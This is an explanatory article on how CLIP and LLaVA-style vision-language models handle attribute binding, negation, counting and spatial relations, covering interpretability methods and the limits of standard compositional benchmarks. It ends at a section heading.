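# How CLIP and LLaVA-style vision-language models handle attribute binding, negation, counting and spatial language

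## How do CLIP and LLaVA-style models compare an image with a sentence?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that relates images to text. People use VLMs to search photo collections by description, caption pictures and answer questions about them. These models are good at naming what a picture contains, but have more trouble with phrases whose meaning depends on how the named things combine: which colour belongs to which object (attribute binding), what is absent (negation), how many of each object there are (counting), and what is to the left of what (spatial language).

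Most research on these failures concerns two designs. A dual encoder turns the image into one vector and the sentence into another, and measures the angle between them. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the standard example. A LLaVA-style model instead turns the image into several hundred vectors and feeds them to a language model, which writes text in reply. LLaVA (Large Language and Vision Assistant) dates from 2023, and Qwen-VL, InternVL, Gemma 3 and Pixtral use the same design.

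### CLIP: one vector for the image, one for the text

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) uses one network to process an image, such as a picture of a red cube next to a blue sphere, and a separate network to process its caption, "a red cube and a blue sphere". *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes how the two networks were trained together, from scratch, on 400 million image–caption pairs from the internet.

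The image network is usually a vision transformer. One widely used version, ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, divides the picture into a 24-by-24 grid of 576 square patches, each 14 pixels wide. A linear layer turns each patch's pixels into a vector, and the network adds a position embedding, a learned vector that marks the patch's location. In every layer, attention lets each patch vector take in information from all the others. An extra vector, the class token (CLS), starts out the same for every picture and collects information from the patches as it passes through the layers. CLIP uses the final CLS vector as its summary of the image and does not use the final patch vectors in the comparison.

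CLIP splits the caption into words and word pieces, then adds a start token before them and an end-of-text token (EOS) after them. In the text network, each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. Because EOS comes last, it can attend to the whole caption, so CLIP uses the EOS vector from the top layer as its summary of the sentence.

Two linear projections map the summaries into a shared space, and CLIP scales each result to length one, giving $u$ for the image and $v$ for the text. Their dot product $u \cdot v$ is the cosine of the angle between them, called the cosine similarity, and it is CLIP's only measure of how well the picture and caption match. The image vector doesn't depend on the caption, so a search engine can save computation by computing the vectors for a million photographs once and storing them. For the same reason, the caption cannot direct the image encoder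 towards the part of the picture that matters.

Position and word order enter the two encoders through position embeddings and backward-looking attention. Training determines how much of this information remains in the two summary vectors.

### The contrastive loss on three pairs

Training presents the pairs in batches of 32,768. For a batch of $N$ pairs, CLIP computes the similarity $s_{ij}$ of every image $i$ with every caption $j$, and training minimises

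$$L=-\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j}e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right].$$

In the first term, each image is a multiple-choice question with all the captions in the batch as options. In the second, each caption is the question and the images are the options. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much small differences in similarity matter. Training also adjusts $\tau$, which starts at 0.07, and Radford and colleagues capped $1/\tau$ at 100.

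A batch of three, with invented similarities, shows the arithmetic:

| | "a red cube and a blue sphere" | "a dog on a lawn" | "a mug to the left of a plate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture of the cube and sphere | 0.30 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| Picture of the dog | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Picture of the mug and plate | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 |

With $1/\tau = 100$, the first row becomes 30, 26 and 25. The true caption's probability is then $e^{30}/(e^{30}+e^{26}+e^{25})$, or 0.976, and its negative logarithm is 0.025. Every row and column of the table holds the same three values, so the loss for the batch is also 0.025. Assigning equal probability to all three options would give a loss of $\ln 3$, about 1.10. The loss falls whenever a true pair scores higher than the mismatched pairs in the batch, regardless of which features of the picture and the words produced the difference.

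SigLIP, a later dual encoder that many newer systems use, changes two parts of this scheme, as Pham, Hoffmann and colleagues explain in *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026). It replaces the CLS token, which passes through all the layers, with a learned query that gathers information from the patch vectors after the last layer. Its loss is computed separately for each image–caption combination, as a match or a mismatch, whereas CLIP normalises over the whole batch. The mismatches still come from the other pairs in the batch.

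### LLaVA: image tokens in a language model

Liu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, built LLaVA by connecting CLIP's image encoder to Vicuna, a language model tuned for conversation. The cube-and-sphere picture passes through the vision transformer as before, but LLaVA uses the patch vectors. A small trained component, the projector, converts each patch vector to the format of the language model's word vectors. In the first LLaVA, the projector was a single matrix $W$, applied as $H_v = W \cdot Z_v$, where $Z_v$ holds the patch vectors and $H_v$ the converted ones. *Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, which replaced the matrix with a two-layer network and used the 336-pixel encoder. According to the training details in *OnceSelect* (2026), the projector in the 7-billion-parameter version takes vectors of 1,024 numbers from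 the encoder's second-to-last layer and returns vectors of 4,096.

These 576 outputs are the image tokens. The language model receives them in one sequence with the vectors for the words of the question, an input that Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, write as $X=[E_A;E_T]$, image part and text part. From there on the model treats both kinds alike. Each position in the sequence has a running vector, the residual stream, and every layer $l$ adds two contributions to it:

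$$h_i^{l}=h_i^{l-1}+a_i^{l}+f_i^{l}.$$

The term $f$ comes from a feed-forward network that works on each position alone. The term $a$ comes from attention, the only route by which information moves between positions. Several attention heads work side by side in each layer. A head computes a query for the position that is to receive information, and a key and a value for every position that might supply some. It compares the query with the keys, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values with those weights:

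$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}+M\right)V.$$

Here $d_k$ is the dimension of the key vectors, and the mask $M$ blocks attention to later positions. If the question is "What colour is the cube?", an attention head at the final word can attend to the image tokens that cover the cube and copy information from them. When the image comes before the question, the mask prevents the image tokens from attending to the question, but the question's words can still attend selectively to the image tokens.

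After the last layer, a LLaVA-style model converts the residual stream at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It picks one, appends it and repeats. To get a matching score from such a model, Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, ask it whether the image shows what a given text describes and use the probability of "Yes" as the score. This puts the model and CLIP on the same task.

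Liu and colleagues trained LLaVA in two stages. They first froze the image encoder and the language model and trained only the projector, on 595,000 captioned images. They then trained the projector and the language model on 158,000 instructions with answers, which the text-only model GPT-4 had written from captions and object coordinates. Some of these instructions are questions about object counts and relative positions, so LLaVA was trained directly on details that web captions seldom state.

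Newer models still use this design. Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*, joined a frozen vision encoder to a frozen 743-billion-parameter language model and trained only a 50-million-parameter projector. The encoder is usually still CLIP or a relative. Qwen2.5-VL's developers train its encoder in a CLIP-style stage before training all the parts together (*A failure of Imagination*, 2026). Qwen3-VL starts from SigLIP-2, merges each two-by-two block of patches into one image token, and also feeds features from several encoder layers into deeper layers of the language model (*Qwen3-VL Technical Report*, 2025). The *STEP3-VL-10B Technical Report* (2026) describes slow convergence when training with DINOv3, an encoder that learns from images without captions.

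### What the second design keeps

A LLaVA-style model keeps the patch vectors and combines them with the text before producing an answer. Li and colleagues tested both differences from CLIP on models that share its frozen image encoder. Their tests included What'sUp, a set of controlled photographs that show, for example, a mug to the left or right of a plate. A pair counts as correct only if the model chooses the correct caption for both photographs, so random guessing scores 25% and always choosing "left" scores zero.

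On one left–right subset, a retrained LLaVA-1.5 got 68.9% of the pairs right, while a version that received only the CLS vector got 8.7%. Reducing the image from 576 vectors to one removes capacity as well as location information, so the loss of location may not explain the whole gap. Still, the patches carry information that this model could not get from the CLS vector.

In the other, more surprising experiment, Li and colleagues converted LLaVA-1.5 into a model that, like CLIP, outputs one vector per input and compares vectors by cosine. They trained it with a contrastive loss. The converted model got 95.1% of the same pairs right when it received a question with the image, and none when it didn't. A single vector compared by cosine can therefore distinguish left from right, provided the network receives the question before it compresses the image. CLIP's image encoder never receives a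 question. Training data alone does not explain the gap, because CLIP stayed at 1.9% after fine-tuning on LLaVA-1.5's data.

### Four minimal pairs

Researchers test the four abilities with captions that differ as little as possible. The wrong one is the foil.

For attribute binding, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) compare the captions "red cube and blue sphere" and "blue cube and red sphere" in *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*. The captions contain the same words, so a bag-of-concepts representation, which records which concepts are present but not how they combine, is identical for both.

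Compositional counting has the same structure. For a picture of three circles and five triangles, the correct caption is "three circles and five triangles" and the foil is "five circles and three triangles". A model could detect that there are eight shapes, or that there are three of one shape and five of the other, and still choose the foil.

The captions "the mug is left of the plate" and "the mug is right of the plate" differ by one word, but a bag of concepts for the image doesn't show which caption is correct. Both arrangements contain one mug and one plate, and "left" is not a property of any single patch. It is a relation between the two objects, which a bag of concepts leaves out.

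Negation is different because "a dog" and "not a dog" share their only noun, and nothing in a picture of an empty lawn corresponds to "not". A bag of concepts for "not a dog" still includes the dog, which makes the caption more similar to pictures of dogs even though it excludes them.

### Why ordinary captions reward a bag of concepts

In the batch of three, a model needs only "cube" or "sphere" to tell the cube picture's caption from the other two, so a bag of concepts can reach the loss of 0.025. If the first row gains a fourth option, "a blue cube and a red sphere", a bag of concepts must give it the same score as the true caption, 0.30. The probability of the right answer then drops to 0.49, and the loss for that picture rises to 0.71. To bring the loss below $\ln 2$, about 0.69, the model has to represent which colour goes with which object, because better recognition of cubes, spheres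 or colours would still leave the two captions tied.

Researchers call such a rival a hard negative, and *Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) notes that training batches rarely include one. CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs in batches of 32,768. If the exact swap of a caption appeared once in that data and batches were random, the two captions would have about a 1 in 12,000 chance of sharing a batch in each pass through the data, and roughly a 1 in 400 chance over all 32 passes.

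In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) made this argument and tested one consequence of it, that scrambling should lower accuracy only slightly if matching captions to photographs does not require order. They shuffled the words of the captions in two standard retrieval collections, and in other runs cut the images into strips or nine squares and rearranged the pieces. Most models lost only a little accuracy.

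An earlier paper, *A Fistful of Words* (Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues, 2021), scrambled captions during training instead of at test time. It reduced 90% of about 2.9 million captions to at most four shuffled words each, leaving out the most common words. A CLIP-like model trained on the result named the objects in ImageNet photographs correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 29.5% for a model trained on intact captions. The result doesn't measure binding, because the text encoder had already learned from ordinary prose and a model that treats a caption as a bag of concepts can still name objects. It does show that the syntax of captions contributes little to object naming, the skill people valued CLIP for.

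Pham and colleagues also point out that a long caption contains many words that each help to identify its image, whereas a short caption such as "a red couch" is harder to match from its separate words, because many images contain a couch and something red. Training captions contain few examples of negation. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Know "No" Better*, found negation words in only 0.70% of the captions in LAION-400M, a public dataset for training CLIP-type models. Even those words often have nothing to do with what the image shows, as when the caption of a recipe photograph says that the cook will not fail.

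The training objective allows a bag-of-concepts representation but does not require one, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues offer their account as a hypothesis. They added swapped captions to the batch as hard negatives, as in the four-option row above, and CLIP improved on their tests of word order and attributes. But when Li and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with negatives that swapped "left" and "right", it still performed at chance. They had frozen CLIP's image encoder, but training SigLIP on the same data with its image encoder unfrozen did not help either. A lack of hard negatives therefore cannot fully explain the failure, at least for spatial language.

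## How do researchers find out what a model computes inside?

A wrong answer doesn't show where a model went wrong. If CLIP matches a picture of a red cube and a blue sphere to the caption "blue cube and red sphere", its image vector may not encode which colour goes with which shape, or the vector may encode this but the comparison with the caption fails to use it. To tell these cases apart, researchers either read the vectors inside the model or change them and measure the effect on the output.

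Both approaches need access to the model's internals, which outside researchers do not have for closed frontier models. Most of this work on LLaVA-style models therefore uses open-weight models of roughly 2 to 12 billion parameters, such as LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026) is an exception, covering Gemma-4-26B and InternVL3-38B. Researchers mostly do not know whether the findings carry over to the largest commercial systems.

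### Linear probes and their controls

A linear probe is a simple classifier that a researcher trains on a model's internal vectors while the model stays frozen. Suppose the researcher renders 2,000 pictures, half with a red cube and a blue sphere and half with the colours swapped, and records CLIP's image vector $h$ for each. The probe learns weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that $w \cdot h + b$ is positive for red cubes and negative for blue ones. If it classifies 95% of new pictures correctly, the vectors contain information that distinguishes the two arrangements. That information could be something other than binding. If the cube is always on the left, for example, the colour of the left half of the picture is enough to tell the arrangements apart.

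High accuracy can also come from the probe's own capacity to learn. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with ELMo, an early language model, and probes that predict a word's part of speech. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe can learn only by memorising. They subtracted accuracy on the control task from accuracy on the real task to get the probe's selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about ELMo.

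Controls can also reverse a comparison between layers. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). Curves of probe accuracy by layer, a common way to show where a property "appears" in a network, are therefore hard to interpret without a control. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) also discusses comparing results with those of probes trained on simpler representations. For images, these could be raw pixels or the vectors of an untrained network.

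*Excess Separability* (2026) notes that a failed linear probe shows only that the property is not linearly decodable at the chosen point. The information may be at another token, in another layer, or in a form that a linear classifier can't separate.

### The logit lens

The logit lens reads vectors without training anything. A language model's last step uses an unembedding matrix $W_U$ to give each token a score, or logit. The logit lens applies the same matrix to any position $i$ and layer $l$:

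$$\text{softmax}(h_i^{l}\,W_U).$$

The output is a ranked list of the words closest to that vector. Neo and colleagues applied the method to the image tokens of LLaVA-1.5-7B. There was no obvious reason for it to work there, since LLaVA isn't trained to predict words at those positions. In 170 photographs with one large object, an average of 23.7% of the object's tokens produced the object's name in the best layer for each image. That layer was usually late, on average 25.7 out of 33. Some tokens produced finer detail, such as "diam", presumably for "diamond", on a patterned sweater. In Qwen2-VL-2B, an average of only 6.5% of the object's tokens produced its name.

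The remaining tokens may still carry information. In *LatentLens*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) compared image tokens with the vectors that words have inside whole sentences, drawn from about three million captions. Averaged over 15 models and all the layers studied, this made 68% of image tokens interpretable, compared with 24% for the logit lens, so the logit lens often fails on tokens that another method can interpret. GPT-5 judged interpretability and agreed substantially with human annotators.

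### Why readable information may go unused

A model's internal vector might contain just two numbers. The first is +1 when the cube is red and −1 when it is blue, and the second records the picture's brightness. A probe with weights $(1, 0)$ identifies the cube's colour perfectly. But if the model's next step uses the weights $(0, 1)$, its output depends only on brightness, and swapping the colours doesn't change it. The probe can detect information the model doesn't use because its weights are trained to answer the researcher's question, while the model's own weights stay fixed.

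CLIP is a clear case because its readout, the step that turns internal information into an answer, is so simple. With image vector $u$ and caption vectors $v_A$ and $v_B$, the choice between two captions depends on

$$u\cdot v_A-u\cdot v_B=u\cdot(v_A-v_B).$$

When CLIP picks between two captions, only the part of the image vector that lies along the difference between the two caption vectors affects the choice. A probe can use the whole image vector, so it can be almost perfect on images for which CLIP picks captions at chance.

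Neo and colleagues found a possible example in LLaVA, where a count could be read from image tokens that the model's description didn't depend on. For a photograph of a bunch of apples, the logit lens gave number words at image tokens in the background. When the researchers replaced those tokens with an average vector, LLaVA's description of the picture stayed the same. The number words also reappeared in the same places, which suggests that the language model had produced them there during its own processing.

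Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, say that probing work from 2016 to 2019 produced a rich catalogue of information present in networks, but they caution against concluding too much from its presence. To find out which information a model uses, researchers have to intervene.

### Ablation and attention knockout

In ablation, researchers remove part of a model's internal state and measure how much worse it performs. Neo and colleagues used this method to find where LLaVA holds the information that identifies an object. They replaced image tokens with the average image token from 50,000 photographs, because setting a vector to zero can give the model an input unlike anything in its training. In their test photographs, the object covered about 2–4% of the picture. The table shows how often LLaVA-1.5's correct identifications became wrong after ablation.

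| Image tokens replaced (average number) | Object missing from description | "Yes, it is there" becomes "No" | Wrong answer to a question about the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| The object's own (12.6) | 33% | 15% | 33% |
| The object's own and adjacent ones (33.4) | 72% | 51% | 87% |
| Those ranked most important by a gradient method (40) | 49% | 36% | 50% |
| Chosen at random (40) | 2% | 0% | 0% |
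| Those with unusually large vectors (3.1) | 5% | 0% | 3% |

The random tokens control for general damage, which makes it convincing that the information sits mostly where the object appears in the picture, with some in neighbouring patches. The last row tests a rival idea, that the model relies on a few background tokens with large vectors that collect information about the whole image. The experiment concerns only which object is present, so it doesn't show that the same tokens hold the object's relation to other objects.

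Attention knockout blocks attention between chosen positions without directly changing their vectors. The researcher sets the mask $M$ in the attention formula to $-\infty$ for a pair of positions, which makes the attention weight between them zero. On 100 questions, Neo and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to the object's tokens and their neighbours. Doing this in layers 1–10 did not hurt performance. LLaVA kept 82% of its correct answers when they blocked layers 15–24, and 67% when they blocked all layers. The last position therefore gets some information directly from the object's tokens, mainly in the later layers. Since LLaVA kept two thirds of its correct answers even with all layers blocked, the information must also reach the last position by other routes, perhaps through the words of the question.

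Knockout can also rule out a proposed route. An earlier study suggested that LLaVA gathers a summary of the image in the last row of image tokens. Blocking the other image tokens from reaching that row had no effect on the answers, at least for questions that ask what an object is.

### Activation patching and interchange interventions

In activation patching, researchers run the model on two inputs, copy one internal vector from the first run into the second, and let the second run continue. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026) describes a typical design for LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. The model answers correctly in the source run, where the object is in the picture, and fails in the base run, where the object has been removed. Researchers then copy the output of one attention head from the source run into the base run. If the correct answer returns, that head's output carried something the answer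 depends on.

Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, damaged the image with noise instead of removing an object, a procedure known as causal tracing, which other researchers have applied to negation in CLIP. They studied BLIP, an older model that feeds the image into a question encoder and then writes an answer. Their measure is the share of the lost probability that a patch restores:

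$$\Gamma=\frac{p_{\text{patched}}-p_{\text{noisy}}}{p_{\text{clean}}-p_{\text{noisy}}}.$$

If noise lowers the probability of the right answer from 0.8 to 0.2 and a patch raises it to 0.5, then $\Gamma = 0.5$. On colour questions, patches had large effects only in the last layer of the question encoder and the last three layers of the answer decoder. Palit and colleagues could not tell whether BLIP makes no use of the image before these layers or whether they override weaker effects from earlier layers.

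Noise destroys many kinds of information at once, so if patching in a vector restores the right answer, researchers still don't know which information the vector contained. An interchange intervention is more specific because researchers copy a vector between two intact inputs that differ in one respect, then check whether the new answer matches the one their hypothesis predicts. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) uses a design like this for text. One prompt lists "cube: red, sphere: blue" and the other lists "sphere: blue, cube: red". Both ask for the cube's color, so the right answer is "red" each time. Researchers then copy a head's output from the first run into the second. If the head carries the word "red", the answer should stay the same, but if it carries "the first pair in the list", the model should wrongly answer "blue", because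 the sphere now comes first. A wrong answer that the hypothesis predicted is much stronger evidence than a general loss of accuracy.

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, used the same logic on images to look for heads that handle position IDs, internal indices for where an object is. They scored each head with the causal mediation score:

$$s=(M(c^*)[a^*]-M(c^*)[a])-(M(c)[a^*]-M(c)[a]).$$

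$M(c)[a]$ is the logit of answer $a$ in the ordinary run, and $M(c^*)$ refers to the run after the patch. The original answer is $a$, and $a^*$ is the answer that the hypothesis predicts. Say the picture shows a red cube and a blue sphere, the question asks for the colour of the cube, and the patch comes from a picture with the colours swapped. Then $a$ is "red" and $a^*$ is "blue". With invented logits:

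| Run | "red" | "blue" | "blue" minus "red" | $s$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 9.0 | 5.0 | −4.0 | |
| Patch head A | 6.5 | 7.0 | +0.5 | 4.5 |
| Patch head B | 8.0 | 5.5 | −2.5 | 1.5 |
| Patch head C | 6.0 | 2.0 | −4.0 | 0 |
| Patch head D | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 |

For head A the score is $0.5-(-4.0)=4.5$, and the answer flips to "blue". Patching head B also shifts the logits toward "blue", but not enough to change the answer. Patching head C lowers both logits equally, so the score is zero, as it should be. Patching head D only lowers the logit for "red", yet the score is nearly as high as for head A. If "green" had a logit of 6.0 in that run, the model would answer "green", and the score would not show it. It helps to check the model's answers as well as the score.

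A high score is evidence that the head's output changes the answer as predicted in this context. Other parts of the model may also produce that change, and the head may not have the same effect in other contexts. *Grounding Isn't Knowing* compared the ten heads that mattered most for locating an object with the ten that mattered most for a spatial relation, and found only two or three in common. According to *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026), a handful of heads account for nearly all of the effect, and they are in early to middle layers in LLaVA and in middle to late layers in InternVL.

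### The trouble with patching only correct answers

Many of these experiments keep only the items the model gets right. Neo and colleagues used photographs in which LLaVA named the object but stopped naming it when noise covered it. Palit and colleagues chose colour questions because BLIP answered 80% of them correctly, compared with 26% for location and 3% for counting. (The counting figure is partly an artefact, since BLIP tends to write digits where the dataset expects words.) This selection is reasonable because a method that measures how well a patch restores the right answer only works on questions the model can answer. As a result, though, researchers least often study the abilities that models struggle with.

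Suppose a model answers 100 two-choice questions by working out 20 and guessing the other 80. If half the guesses are right, it scores 60%. A filter that keeps only correct answers removes the 40 errors and leaves 60 items, 40 of which are lucky guesses. The average patching effect then combines 20 items where a real mechanism produced the answer with 40 where it played no part.

Even a perfect account of the 20 successes would not explain the errors. In a failed run, the same heads may have received the wrong information, produced the right output only for other heads to outweigh it, or never become active. To find out which happened, researchers have to patch the failures too, for example by copying in a vector from a similar item that the model got right. If the answer becomes correct, the fault lay in the vector that was replaced or in the steps that produced it.

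### Steering

Steering adds a chosen direction $d$ to an internal vector:

$$h' = h+\alpha d.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength. A common choice for $d$ is the average difference between two sets of inputs, such as pictures with the mug on the left and pictures with it on the right. Researchers then measure how often the answer changes as intended and whether unrelated answers stay the same. A random direction of equal length is a useful control.

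If steering works, the direction can control the output, but this doesn't establish that the model relies on it for ordinary inputs, because a large $\alpha$ can produce vectors that no real picture would. Patching has less of this problem because the copied vector comes from a real run, although it may still combine with the rest of the second run in an unusual way.

### CLIP's image vector as a sum of heads

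CLIP allows a more direct kind of analysis. Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the final image vector is a sum. Leaving normalisation aside,

$$u=Pz_0+\sum_{l,h}c^{l,h}+\sum_{l}m^{l},$$

where $P$ is the final projection, $z_0$ is the starting class token, $c^{l,h}$ is the projected contribution of head $h$ in layer $l$, and $m^l$ is that of the layer's feed-forward network. The dot product with a caption vector $v$ splits in the same way, so each head has a definite share, $c^{l,h}\cdot v$, in the similarity between image and caption.

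Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, studied versions of CLIP trained on public data. When they replaced the direct contributions of all the feed-forward networks in ViT-L/14 with their averages, ImageNet classification accuracy fell only from 75.3% to 74.1%. Almost all of the direct effect came from the last four attention layers.

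Because head contributions lie in the same space as captions, researchers can describe them with text. The TextSpan algorithm starts with 3,498 sentences that ChatGPT wrote. It picks the sentence whose direction accounts for the most variation in a head's output across images, subtracts that direction, and repeats. An approximation using 60 sentences per head still reached 72.8% accuracy on ImageNet. Gandelsman and colleagues then labeled some heads "colors", "shapes", "counting" and "locations", based on their top sentences.

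It is easy to read too much into these names. The top five sentences for the "counting" head include "Image with six subjects", but also "An image of the number 3" and "The number fifteen". The head may respond to printed numerals as well as to quantities, and even if it does measure quantity, it may not record which objects the number belongs to. The sentences for the "locations" head include "Urban park greenery" and "Cozy home interior", which describe kinds of place rather than spatial relations such as whether a mug is left of a plate. The names also depend on which sentences are in the pool, and the analysis covers only direct effects, so it leaves out what a head contributes through later layers.

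Madasu, Lal and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models*, checked how well such labels fit. They had ChatGPT label the heads of six CLIP models and counted the heads with at least three descriptions that matched the label. Between 15% and 56% of heads met this criterion, depending on the model.

Some labels have causal support. Gandelsman and colleagues tested CLIP on a dataset where it confuses waterbirds with landbirds because of the background. When they replaced the outputs of the heads they had labelled as location-related with their averages, accuracy on the worst-performing group rose from 48% to 73%. Doing the same to five random sets of ten heads gave at most 58%. This shows that the location-related heads carry information about the background, but the experiment did not test counting or spatial relations.

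### Sparse autoencoders

A single number in a model's vector often responds to several unrelated things, such as mobile phones and rulers. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that tries to rewrite the vector as a combination of a few cleaner features from a large dictionary. In the notation of *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025), it computes

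$$\phi(v)=\sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\top}(v-b)\big),\qquad \hat v=W_{\text{dec}}^{\top}\phi(v)+b,$$

where $v$ is the model's vector, $\phi(v)$ holds the feature activations, $\hat v$ is the reconstruction and $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero. In the simplest version, training minimises $\|v-\hat v\|_2^2+\lambda\|\phi(v)\|_1$. The first term rewards accurate reconstruction, and the second rewards using few features.

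Features found in CLIP can appear much more focused than its original neurons. The same paper scores each feature by how similar the images that activate it are. The best original neurons in the layers tested scored 0.01, while the best features of the widest autoencoders reached 1.00. When 71 people judged which of two sets of images was more focused, they agreed with the score 79% of the time. Fixing one feature's activation in CLIP's encoder can also steer LLaVA, inserting the feature's concept into its text or suppressing it.

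In *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025) tested whether the features are reproducible by training five autoencoders with 4,096 features each on the same SigLIP2 vectors, changing only the random starting point. The average similarity of matched features was 0.16, but it was 0.92 for the 512 most active features, which carry about 99% of the total activation. The unstable features were therefore mostly the rare ones. In all four models they studied, including CLIP, most features responded almost exclusively to images or almost exclusively to text.

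Even a perfect dictionary of this kind might not settle the question of binding, because a list of active features can be a bag of concepts. If two objects swapped colours, the change would have to show up in features for combinations such as "red cube", or in activation strengths. A researcher who reads only the names of the active features could miss it.

Work from 2026 has made the features themselves look less trustworthy. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on patch vectors from three image encoders, including SigLIP. The autoencoders reconstructed the vectors well, explaining 89–99% of the variance in all 27 combinations of autoencoder, encoder and dataset. The researchers then had a language model describe each feature from captions of image patches and use the description to predict where the feature would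 be active. The average correlation between predicted and actual activity never exceeded 0.43. The captions lose visual detail, which may partly explain the low correlation. A more basic problem is that this score did not correlate with the similarity score from the earlier CLIP work, even though both are meant to measure interpretability.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained autoencoders with baselines that keep part of their random starting weights frozen. With a probe that could use the five best features together, the baselines came within 3–8% of the fully trained autoencoders. One baseline, which could make only small adjustments to its random dictionary, reconstructed the model's vectors about as well as a trained autoencoder. Good reconstruction and a successful probe are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the units a model computes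 with.

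## What do the standard test scores measure?

Researchers usually learn from a low benchmark score that a model handles binding or spatial language poorly, and only then study its internals. But a low score can have causes other than a lack of the ability being tested, and a high score can come from a shortcut. Early work on CLIP relied heavily on three caption tests, Winoground, ARO and SugarCrepe. Scores for LLaVA-style models are also hard to interpret because these models often favour one answer whatever the picture shows.

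### Winoground: two pictures, two captions

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) has 400 items, assembled by hand. Each has two photographs and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". The model scores all four combinations of caption and image. It passes the text test if the right caption scores higher for both images, the image test if the right image scores higher for both captions, and the group test if it passes both.

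A model that guesses at random passes the text test and the image test 25% of the time each. To pass the group test, it must score both correct image-caption pairs above both wrong ones. Of the 24 possible orderings of the four scores, 4 meet this condition, so a random guesser passes 16.7% of the time.

| | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 89.5% | 88.5% | 85.5% |
| Chance | 25.0% | 25.0% | 16.7% |
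| CLIP (ViT-B/32) | 30.8% | 10.5% | 8.0% |

All of the models scored below chance on the group test. Treating each caption as a bag of concepts would explain this. Both captions would get the same vector, so the same image would score higher for both, and the model would fail the image test on every item.

Some Winoground items require more than composition. One caption describes a photograph of a zebra as something that "starts with Z and ends with A". *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites an analysis in which 19.5% of the items required complex reasoning and 12.5% contained unusual text. A model can therefore fail items for reasons unrelated to binding, and 400 mixed items are too few to measure one ability precisely.

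### ARO: foils that sound wrong

Yuksekgonul and colleagues built a much larger test, ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), with more than 50,000 items. Most show one image with a correct caption, such as "the crouched cat and the open door", and a wrong one that swaps the adjectives, "the open cat and the crouched door". The score is the share of items where the model picks the correct caption, so guessing would score about 50%. In the word-order part, the model chooses among the original caption and four scrambled versions, so guessing would score about 20%. CLIP scored 62% on attributes, and BLIP scored 88%.

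A reader can tell that a caption mentioning "an open cat" is wrong without seeing the picture. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gave the captions, without the images, to Vera, a model that rates how plausible a statement is, and to a second model that rates grammar.

| Part of ARO | Chance | Best of 17 CLIP models | Plausibility only | Grammar only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relations | 50% | 53.9% | 61.7% | 59.6% |
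| Attributes | 50% | 63.4% | 82.6% | 58.4% |
| Word order (COCO captions) | 20% | 44.9% | 59.8% | 74.3% |

The flaw mainly undermines high scores. CLIP's low scores still indicate a weakness, since it did badly even with clues in the wording. But a model that scores 85% on attributes may have learned which captions sound normal.

Fine-tuning can teach CLIP to reject wrong captions, or foils, by recognizing how they were altered. Hsieh and colleagues compared ordinary fine-tuning of CLIP with the version that Yuksekgonul and colleagues had trained on swapped captions. On foils made by mechanically swapping words, accuracy was 68.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 94.4% after training on swaps. On more natural swaps, the gap was much smaller, with scores of 70.8% and 75.3%. After training on foils with an added "no" or "not", CLIP rejected 99.5% of such foils in the test. Only the wrong captions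 had a negation word added, so CLIP could do this by avoiding any caption that contained one.

### What SugarCrepe changed

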